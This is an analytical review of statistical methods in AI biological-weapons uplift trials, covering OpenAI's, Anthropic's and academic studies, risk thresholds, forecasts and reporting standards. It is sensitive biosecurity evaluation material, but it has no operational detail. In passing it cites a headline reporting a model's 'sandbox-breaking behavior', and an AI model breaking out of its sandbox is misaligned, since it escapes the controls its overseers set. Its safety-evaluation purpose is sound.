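Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction is for scientists who try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one worked. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, so he concludes that correcting for dozens of tests hid a result that should have worried people. Marcus adds that a non-significant result from groups of 25 could not have shown that GPT-4 was harmless.

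The best counter-argument is that accuracy was one of five measures, and OpenAI did not name it as the primary outcome. If completeness had produced the significant result instead, critics could have called that the obvious test. Five overall scores in two groups give ten tests that could have been called obvious, with a 40% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent. Correcting for ten tests would lower the threshold to 0.005, and OpenAI's footnote doesn't include the P value needed to check whether total accuracy would meet it.

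I think Marcus is right about the main question, but two of his supporting arguments are weaker than they look.

He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results, like those for the 22 steps in the laboratory trial, are not independent, and chance could put the GPT-4 group ahead on all five much more often than that.

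Marcus points out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. He describes those with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. A one-sided Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives P = 0.17, and this was one of ten such comparisons. Picking out the most striking of the ten tends to exaggerate the effect.

Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 made experts more accurate overall needs only one test, with no correction, if the team chose that test in advance. To claim that GPT-4 helped with at least one of the tasks, the team must correct for all of them. The study is suggestive evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 improved experts' written answers. It doesn't support OpenAI's summary that the uplift was "at most" mild, because the company also says the study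 could detect only very large effects. Marcus proposes repeating the study with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the argument about the correction.

OpenAI and Marcus agree more than their dispute suggests. OpenAI says that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but that a false negative may be much worse when testing whether a model is dangerous. Researchers could accept more false positives by raising the significance threshold, but they would have to choose it before seeing the data. For a doubling from 6.6% in a trial of 153 people, the formula above gives a power of about 39% at a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and about 70% at 0.20.

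Unlike OpenAI, Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests across their secondary outcomes, the four tasks after the warm-up. They argue that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill, so correcting would be too conservative. That is reasonable for a claim about one task, but the chance of at least one false alarm in four independent tests is 19%. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, even the cell culture result among participants who followed the attendance rules (P = 0.025) would not be significant. They write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

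### Pooling the five tasks

Instead of testing each task separately, researchers can combine them. Hong and colleagues did this with a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects, called the prior, and updates it with the data. In simplified form, the model is

log odds of success = task difficulty + personal skill + AI effect

where the AI effect applies only to people in the AI arm. It consists of an average effect shared by all tasks and an adjustment for each task. The personal skill term allows for the fact that the same people tended to pass task after task.

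The model uses partial pooling, which pulls each task's estimate towards the average, and does so more strongly when the task provides less information. Cell culture had 95 successes, so its estimate depends mostly on its own data, while RNA quantification had only 13, so its estimate depends more on the other tasks. Estimating each task separately would leave the estimates as noisy as before, and assuming that AI had the same effect on every task would ignore real differences between them.

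The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks, whereas the observed ratio was 0.79. The observed ratio depends on nine people. The model uses every success and failure on all five tasks to estimate how often people would complete all three. Its estimate is less noisy, but it relies on the model's assumptions about how the tasks are related.

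Hong and colleagues also used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies inside the credible interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

Hong and colleagues say their estimate excludes effects above about 2.6-fold. This limit is the upper end of the credible interval for a typical single task, and the model still leaves a 2.5% probability of a larger effect on such a task. The confidence interval for the primary outcome, completing all three core tasks, has the same upper end by coincidence (observed ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62).

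### What the prior does

A prior has more influence when there is less data. In a simplified example, combining the primary outcome's ratio of 0.79 with a very wide prior centred on no effect gives a ratio of about 0.81, with an interval of 0.26 to 2.5. A narrower prior with the same centre, which gives a 95% probability to ratios between about 0.4 and 2.7, gives 0.91, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.9. The data are the same in both cases, so the second interval is much narrower only because of the prior.

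Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative, meaning that they make extreme values less likely without excluding them. These priors probably matter little for the cell culture estimate. They could matter more for the estimate of how much the AI effect varies between tasks, because that estimate is based on only five tasks. The prediction for a new task depends on this variation.

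Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the calculation (scores closer to zero are better). The versions that included personal skill scored much better (−309.0 and −310.8) than those that did not (−362.7 and −364.9), but partial pooling barely improved on treating the tasks separately. The data therefore strongly support allowing for skill, while the case for pooling rests mostly on the judgement that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent across the versions, although the estimates for individual tasks differed.

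The tasks also overlap in a way that the personal skill term doesn't fully capture. Only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production, so part of any benefit in cell culture would reappear in the virus production results, and the pooled estimate would count it twice.

The analysis was also post hoc: the team chose it after seeing the results, because so few people had completed the tasks. They were then free to choose which tasks to pool, which prior to use and which version to report, and other reasonable choices might have given a different answer. Hong and colleagues labelled the analysis clearly and published their code, so others can try the alternatives, but the 85.5% probability doesn't account for the choices that led to the model. The same analysis would be more convincing in a new trial that registered it in advance, and it would probably be a better main test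 than counting the few people who complete everything.

### Description instead of hypothesis tests

Adequate power is so hard to achieve that some researchers would rather give up on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for doing so, based on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task of getting bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice.

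| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Produced the protein, as confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

With only ten participants, the trial can establish little. The gap of 40 percentage points on the first attempt has a 95% interval of roughly −16 to 73 points. The P values come from Fisher's exact test, which, with five people per arm, gives a significant result only if the arms differ by at least four successes. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have reduced the difference between the arms.

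The researchers argue that hypothesis tests of uplift do not make sense because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and uplift is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and how people respond to the AI's advice. In their early trials, such observation revealed that a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 with its "deep research" mode seemed to solve the problem, but users then complained that the answers were too long.

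Small studies are good at finding common problems of this kind. If a problem affects half of all users, the probability that at least one of five participants will run into it is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%. For a problem that affects one user in 20, the probability is only 23%.

The more participants differ, the more easily one arm can get the better ones by luck, so the more a trial needs random assignment, a larger sample and some measure of chance error.

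The researchers also say that nobody currently needs uplift studies to give a go or no-go answer. OpenAI designed its study as a possible tripwire, a signal that a model calls for caution and further testing. For that purpose, someone has to decide whether the uplift is large enough to matter, and a list of mistakes isn't enough to decide that. An estimate with an interval is often more useful than a label of "significant" or "not significant", but the study still needs enough people to make the interval reasonably narrow.

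Instead of a power calculation, the researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the arm should have about 100 people. This has some logic, because such an attacker would make up to about 100 attempts on average, so a 1% chance of success per attempt would give roughly a 50% chance of eventually succeeding.

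If each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. A trial would need about 300 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The team argues against hypothesis tests but still proposes running one or more large studies, possibly through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people. Researchers would then turn those points into benchmarks that they could run cheaply on every new model. This would make good use of an expensive trial, but they would still have to check the benchmarks against real users from time to time. In the British medical study, simulated patients did far better than real ones and failed to predict which cases people would find difficult.

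## What a result can say about real-world risk

Even a very precise trial measures only how much AI changed the success of its own participants at its own tasks. To turn this into a claim about danger, someone has to judge how many people would attempt an attack and how their attempts would differ from the trial. In the simplest form,

expected number of successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that each one succeeds.

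An uplift trial provides evidence about the second factor. AI might also increase the first, by convincing people who would otherwise never have started that a project is feasible. Researchers can't measure that effect with volunteers who have already signed up for a laboratory study.

### From a student laboratory to an attack

The result of the 153-person laboratory trial could understate or overstate the danger at each step from the trial to the real world.

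| Step | Why the danger could be greater | Why the danger could be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| From students to people who want to do harm | Attackers may work for years rather than eight weeks, and may get help from other people | Attackers may be less able than college students, and have to work in secret |
| From separate tasks to a whole project | AI may also help with parts of the project that the trial left out | Every extra part is another chance to fail |
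| From one route to all routes | AI may help people find an easier route | People may already have an easier route that doesn't need AI |
| From the tested models to current ones | Newer models may give better advice | Public versions have safety filters, which the tested models lacked |

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks (molecular cloning in particular) and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site adds that the harmless virus in the trial is generally simpler to build than influenza. The 5% to 7% of participants who completed the core tasks therefore might not have been able to build a dangerous virus, and the share of similar people who could build one in eight weeks is presumably lower.

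A trial that leaves out the hardest step of a project can get the risk ratio right and still greatly exaggerate the number of extra successes with AI. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 50% to 62.5%. The chance of passing all five rises from 3.1% to 9.5%, so a risk ratio of 1.25 at each step becomes 3.05 for the project. If the project also has a sixth step that only 1% of people pass, with or without AI, the ratio is still 3.05, but the difference shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 0.06.

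More time and motivation would raise success rates in both arms, so they could make the uplift larger or smaller. Over a year, the control arm might have caught up at cell culture, in which case AI would mainly have saved time. But few people in either arm finished molecular cloning, and a trial longer than eight weeks might have shown a benefit there.

Testing a single route can overstate or understate the danger because an attacker can choose another one. Suppose route A has a 1% chance of success and route B has a 4% chance. If AI raises the chance for route A to 3%, a trial of route A will show a tripling, but a sensible attacker would still choose route B and the danger would be unchanged. If AI instead raises the chance for route B to 12%, the danger triples, but a trial of route A will show no effect. Results seem to vary by route, since Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift for only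 one of four kinds of weapon.

### How forecasters changed their estimates of risk

Nobody can calculate all these adjustments from data, but people can estimate them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. It asked them for the probability that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage.

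The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range also narrowed a lot, although this may be partly because people had seen each other's forecasts.

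Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised the median outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. One reason could be that much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from experts, whose chances would not change as much. If a third of the risk came from people whose chances AI multiplied by five, the total risk would be

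2/3 + (1/3 × 5) = 2.3 times as high,

which is the increase the forecasters expected. They may also have doubted that success in the trial would carry over to a real project.

These forecasts are a reasonable way to estimate real-world risk from a trial result, but their margins of error should be wide, because the same people were badly wrong about the trial itself. The median virologist expected 30% of the control arm and 40% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The risk forecasts are also harder to check than those predictions, since a year without an outbreak would hardly help anyone decide whether the risk was 0.3% or 0.7%.

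### Anthropic's planning trial

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before there is agreement on the overall risk. Anthropic has published more than most about how it uses uplift trials to make these decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists only Anthropic as having run one, but it seems to leave out older studies, such as OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and Meta's test of Llama 3.

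Anthropic describes a controlled trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a report on the models' abilities and safety tests). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it assigned people at random.

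| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis had suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out a dangerous level of help. It released Opus 4 with the stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections.

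Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions whether Anthropic's evaluations supported this decision, and quotes the company's description of it as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic wasn't claiming to have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. Everyone in the trial, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors. The company also relied on automated tests and on biosecurity specialists' interviews with the model. Anthropic considers written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios, but applied a similar threshold to them as a precaution.

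### How uncertain the ratio is

With so few people in each group, the ratio of 2.53 could be far from the true value. How far depends on what the "±" in the results means, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average scores with and without AI, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are their standard errors, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√[(*s*₁/*m*₁)² + (*s*₀/*m*₀)²].

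Suppose each group had nine people and the ± is the standard deviation of individual scores. A standard deviation of 13 points then gives a standard error of 13/√9 = 4.3 points for a group's average, and the formula gives 0.19. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*<sup>1.96 × 0.19</sup>, or about 1.44, gives the ends of a 95% interval, which for Opus 4 are 1.8 and 3.6. The table repeats the calculation for two other possible meanings of the ±.

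| If the ± is | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Opus 4's interval includes the limit of 2.8 in all three cases, so Anthropic was right not to treat a result of 2.53 as a pass. Sonnet 4's interval stays below 2.8 only in the first case. If either of the other cases is correct, the trial alone could not have cleared Sonnet 4, although the model also scored lower than Opus 4 on the automated virology tests.

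Both ratios are sensitive to small changes in the control group's scores because they divide by its low average. If one of the nine control participants had scored 10% instead of 33%, the control average would have fallen to 22.4%, and Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8.

### Why a ratio needs its baseline

The same ratio can represent very different absolute changes. Doubling a success rate of 5% adds one success for every 20 people who use AI, while doubling a rate of 50% adds one for every two. The baseline also limits how large the ratio can be.

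| Score or success rate without AI | Needed for a ratio of 2.8 | Needed for a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 25% | 70% | 125%, impossible |
| 50% | 140%, impossible | 250%, impossible |

Anthropic's control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold of 5. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

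More generous grading would make this worse by raising the control group's score and so lowering the largest possible ratio. A company that sets its threshold as a ratio should estimate the baseline first, and ideally also set a threshold for the difference between the groups' scores.

The laboratory trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, can't establish that a determined person's chances of completing a whole project would rise by less than Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. The upper end of the interval for completing all three core tasks was 2.62, just below the threshold, but the interval describes what typical novices did with separate tasks and supplied materials. The two trials also measured different things, and a score of 63% for a plan doesn't mean a 63% chance of carrying it out.

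### Anthropic's newer decisions are about experts

Anthropic has since changed which people its decisions focus on. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's third-party summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it.

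In a virology uplift trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's *RSP Evaluations*. The drop is an improvement on the trial's measure, but one critical failure could be enough to stop an attack, so it might have changed few people's chances of success.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic now treats several models as able to give this kind of help to people with basic training. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, which tested older models and did not rule out a considerable benefit. Anthropic's assessments now focus on a second threshold, CB-2, and on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

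Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. None of the reports submitted so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

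These figures are people's guesses about what would have happened without AI. Taken literally, they mean that 16 hours with the model replaced about 120 hours of work, but such guesses were a poor guide to uplift in the laboratory trial. A control group of experts without the model would give a much better estimate. MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic scale up its evaluations with human participants and work with outside organisations on new tests for CB-2.

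thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants Anthropic to clarify what result would have led to a different one. The thresholds of 2.8 and 5 in the 2025 trial were flawed, but at least readers could compare them with the result.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Some critics think novice trials were always the wrong measure of catastrophic risk. Experts know what to ask a model and can spot its mistakes, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for a long time. They also point out that past attackers often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the US. The critics worry most about someone who already has some expertise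 and is stuck on a few specific problems that a chatbot could solve.

In a recent case that fits this argument, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). But one case can't show how much of the danger comes from experts and how much from novices, especially since scientists are more likely than other people to ask an AI detailed questions about biology.

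The main argument for novice trials is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a PhD in biology, would then have about 300 such people without the PhD and 0.2 with one. If each expert had a 10% chance of success, the novices would pose the same total risk if each had a 1 in 15,000 chance.

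This calculation assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack. They may also have better access to laboratories and be able to do more damage. But the calculation shows why a small benefit to novices could matter, and why a novice trial can't rule out such a benefit. A trial with 77 people in each arm could not detect an increase from zero to 1 in 15,000.

The evidence on whether experts benefit first is mixed. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more than students, but the experts used a less restricted model. In Meta's hacking test, only the novices appeared to gain. Experts have little to gain on work they can already do, and would probably benefit most on problems just outside their own field.

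Experts are also harder to test because their experience varies widely. One may be a biologist with three years of laboratory experience and another a professor with twenty, which makes a small comparison between two arms very noisy. A crossover trial would reduce this noise, as long as what experts learn from the AI on one task doesn't help them with the next.

As the critics argue, expert trials are better for early warning. Novice trials are still worth running because they test for a different danger, a large increase in the number of people who could do serious harm. A company that tests only novices could easily mistake a small gain among them for proof that the model is safe.

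### Newer models and the same problems

The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old when Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November 2026. The older models made several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse with poorly written prompts. This weakness may matter more for novices, who often leave out important details or use the wrong words. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with better models could find greater uplift.

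Better advice might have changed the cloning result. After the recount, 29 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had made a workable choice. If better advice had led the other 31 to make one too, the result would have depended on how well they did at the bench.

| Success rate at the bench among the other 31 people | Successes in the AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |
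| 21%, half the rate of the first 29 | about 18 of 77 (24%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| 41%, the same rate as the first 29 | about 25 of 77 (32%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |

The same improvement in advice could therefore produce no uplift or a risk ratio of about 1.75. Even the middle row assumes that everyone follows the advice, which people in the British medical trial often failed to do. Better advice on cloning also wouldn't necessarily change the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

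Newer models also remain weak at some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs that is separate from LAB-Bench, gave five AI agents records from real research and asked them to choose the next step in 20 situations. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint.

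That test may slightly underrate the models, because Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, and another choice could also have been sensible. It also covers research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, which are harder than following an established method. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks and also tests models without human participants. These benchmarks can suggest where a new trial might find uplift, but they don't measure it.

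People outside a trial may not get a new model's full abilities. Anthropic released its November 2026 model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions.

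No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the 2030 forecast is right and the control arm's true rate is still 6.6%, a repeat of the same size would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference.

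### Lessons from organising the trial

In a post for METR, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial draws five personal lessons from it. The first is that long trials don't fit companies' release schedules. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model in between.

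Running a trial after release works only if the company can still tighten its safeguards. If the trial finds a problem with a model offered through the company's own service, the company can add a filter, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, the trial would have to happen before release, or the company would have to rely on a trial of a similar model and leave a large margin for error.

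The second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The researcher adds that most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model is easy. That is true if all the models are in one arm, as they were here. Measuring how much each model helps would require a separate arm for each one and many more participants.

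The third lesson is to start piloting trials with experts now, because these will be harder to run. Recruiting teams of experts is difficult, and success at designing something new is harder to define than success at an established laboratory task.

The researcher's fourth lesson is that even a good trial should be one source of evidence among several, since it may underestimate or overestimate what AI can do outside the study. But this trial helped settle how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, researchers could compare it with this baseline of about 7%.

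Companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for dangerous biology questions take months to build, and using them early gives companies time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions the filters block. A company that starts work only after a trial finds a large uplift will have to restrict the model or accept the extra risk until the filter is ready.

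## Standards for designing and reporting these trials

Companies and governments can judge a trial only by what its researchers report, and many report too little. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers because published uplift studies often give only the main results and leave out how the team ran the study. Of the 53 people they contacted, 16 took part.

Nine of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were already public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect the other three to be published. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although the team tried several times to reach more. The interviews are therefore better evidence about academics and research institutes than about AI companies.

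Companies usually describe their own trials in system cards. One interviewee said these often make it hard to know what participants did: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" They also could not always tell whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Readers who don't know these details can learn little from a reported gain of 20 percentage points.

The system card for Anthropic's 2025 planning trial gives the two-day limit and the size of the groups. A sentence explaining the "±" after each score would have made the precision of the results much clearer.

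### What the existing standards cover

Medical researchers have dealt with poor reporting for decades, mainly by agreeing on checklists. With CONSORT, the checklist for trial results, researchers report how they assigned participants, who knew the assignments, how many people left and what the trial found. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version. SPIRIT, also updated in 2025, is the checklist for the protocol, the full plan a team writes before the trial starts. A reader who has both the protocol and the trial report can check whether the team did what it planned.

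CONSORT-AI extends CONSORT to medical trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it adds 14 items, including the system's version, the origin of its training data, the policy on updates and how people interacted with the system. A related standard, SPIRIT-AI, lists similar information to include in the trial protocol.

The guidelines criticise both AI standards for assuming that the system stays the same during the trial. This seems a little unfair to SPIRIT-AI, which recommends that researchers plan for updates. But a plan has limited use when a company changes its model without telling anyone, as one interviewed researcher suspected had happened.

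Hong and colleagues followed ICH E9(R1), the drug-trial guideline on estimands, in their 153-person laboratory trial. They named three kinds of event that could complicate the comparison for the primary outcome: participants stopping early, withdrawing or breaking the protocol. They didn't list the release of a new model, and didn't need to, because they had defined the treatment as access to all the leading models from three companies, including any released during the trial. A team that defines its treatment as one particular model has to decide in advance what to do if the company replaces it.

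*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these standards, was written by AI researchers and sets out what companies should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

| Standard | What it asks researchers to document | What an uplift trial still needs |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | How the team ran the trial and what it found | Items specific to AI, such as model versions and safety filters |
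| SPIRIT 2025 | The plan, before the trial starts | The same AI items, and a separate report of the results |
| CONSORT-AI | The AI system, its updates and how people used it | Adaptation to general chatbots and to tasks outside medicine |
| ICH E9(R1) | The exact effect the trial estimates | A checklist of what to publish |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a company's model report | Scored criteria for trials with human participants |

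### Whether STREAM covers uplift trials

STREAM's scored criteria explicitly exclude randomised trials, but the document as a whole does not, so the guidelines overstate the exclusion when they apply it to all of STREAM.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A grader gives each a full point, half a point or nothing, depending on how much the company has disclosed. The score measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for benchmarks and describe uplift studies as a different method, so a grader can't give an uplift trial a STREAM score.

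When a company compares a model's benchmark score with that of human experts, STREAM requires it to state how long the experts had and what resources they could use. No scored criterion requires the same information about participants in an uplift trial, even though this is the information the interviewed researcher could not find in system cards.

An appendix to STREAM does give preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that teams report:

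- how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts on it;
- how they recruited participants and what they meant by "novice";
- what the study had enough statistical power to show;
- what they did to prevent and detect rule-breaking;
- what AI training participants received, and which models and safeguards they used.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this version does not cover everything an uplift study may need to report. They refer readers to CONSORT, SPIRIT and the original ICH E9 guideline for the general rules of running trials.

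Uplift trials are also relevant to STREAM's criteria on interpretation, which cover how a company explains the link between its evidence and its conclusion about risk. In the example answer for one of these criteria, a trial with novices is the most important evidence. Another example answer lists results that would have raised the risk level, including an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. These examples are invented, but the 30-point threshold shows how much the choice of measure matters. If an AI model raised completion of the laboratory trial's core tasks from 6.6% to 30%, novices would be about four and a half times as likely to succeed, but the increase of 23.4 percentage points would be below the threshold.

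A team running an uplift trial can use CONSORT for the trial and the STREAM appendix for the AI. A company that relies on the result should also meet STREAM's criteria on interpretation.

### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, presented in 2026 at a workshop on AI governance research, is meant to cover everything in one framework. Four of its five principles are the familiar kinds of validity. The fifth is that others should be able to see, repeat and check what a team did.

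The 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions, each with a reason and the stage of research it applies to. Many repeat standard advice, such as naming one primary outcome in advance. Others are more specific to AI, such as measuring participants' skill with AI before assigning them to arms and looking for harms like over-reliance on the tool or loss of skill. Researchers should also write down beforehand how the AI is supposed to help and how it might fail, so that a null result is easier to explain.

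The framework sets out four levels of openness, and the more of them a study reaches, the stronger the claims it can support.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | The team reports which open-science practices it followed, and how |
| 2. Sharing | The team puts its data, code and materials where others can use them |
| 3. Verification | An independent party confirms that the first two levels are complete and that the code produces the published results |
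| 4. Repeatability | Others rerun the same analysis, try different reasonable analyses of the same data, and repeat the study with new participants |

The three checks in the last level can produce different results. The guidelines cite research from the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. When researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half their original size. A single uplift trial could easily be wrong in the same way, even if its code runs without errors.

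There is also a template sentence for stating a result. It has slots for the population and task, the AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period, and it ends by limiting how far the result generalises. For the laboratory trial, it could read:

*Among adults near Boston with little laboratory experience, eight weeks' access to three companies' mid-2025 AI models multiplied the share who completed three core tasks by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access without AI. Claims about other people, tasks or models require more evidence.*

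The template sentence is clumsy, but it makes overclaiming harder. If Hong and colleagues had used it, they could not have overstated the cell culture result without also giving an interval that includes no improvement. However, it uses the word "caused" even when the interval includes zero, so "the estimated effect was" would be safer.

### The price of a stricter threshold

The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. Less strict thresholds may be acceptable for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people in each group.

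Lowering the significance level of a one-sided test from 0.05 to 0.005 raises *z*<sub>α</sub> from 1.645 to 2.576. In the usual formula, sample size is proportional to (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)². With 90% power, this term rises from (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.57 to (2.576 + 1.282)² = 14.88, so a trial needs about 74% more people. A two-sided test at 0.005 needs an even larger sample.

| Expected success rates | People per arm, one-sided 0.05 | People per arm, one-sided 0.005 | People per arm, two-sided 0.005 |
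|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trial's plan (18.8% and 40.4%) | 72 | 126 | 141 |
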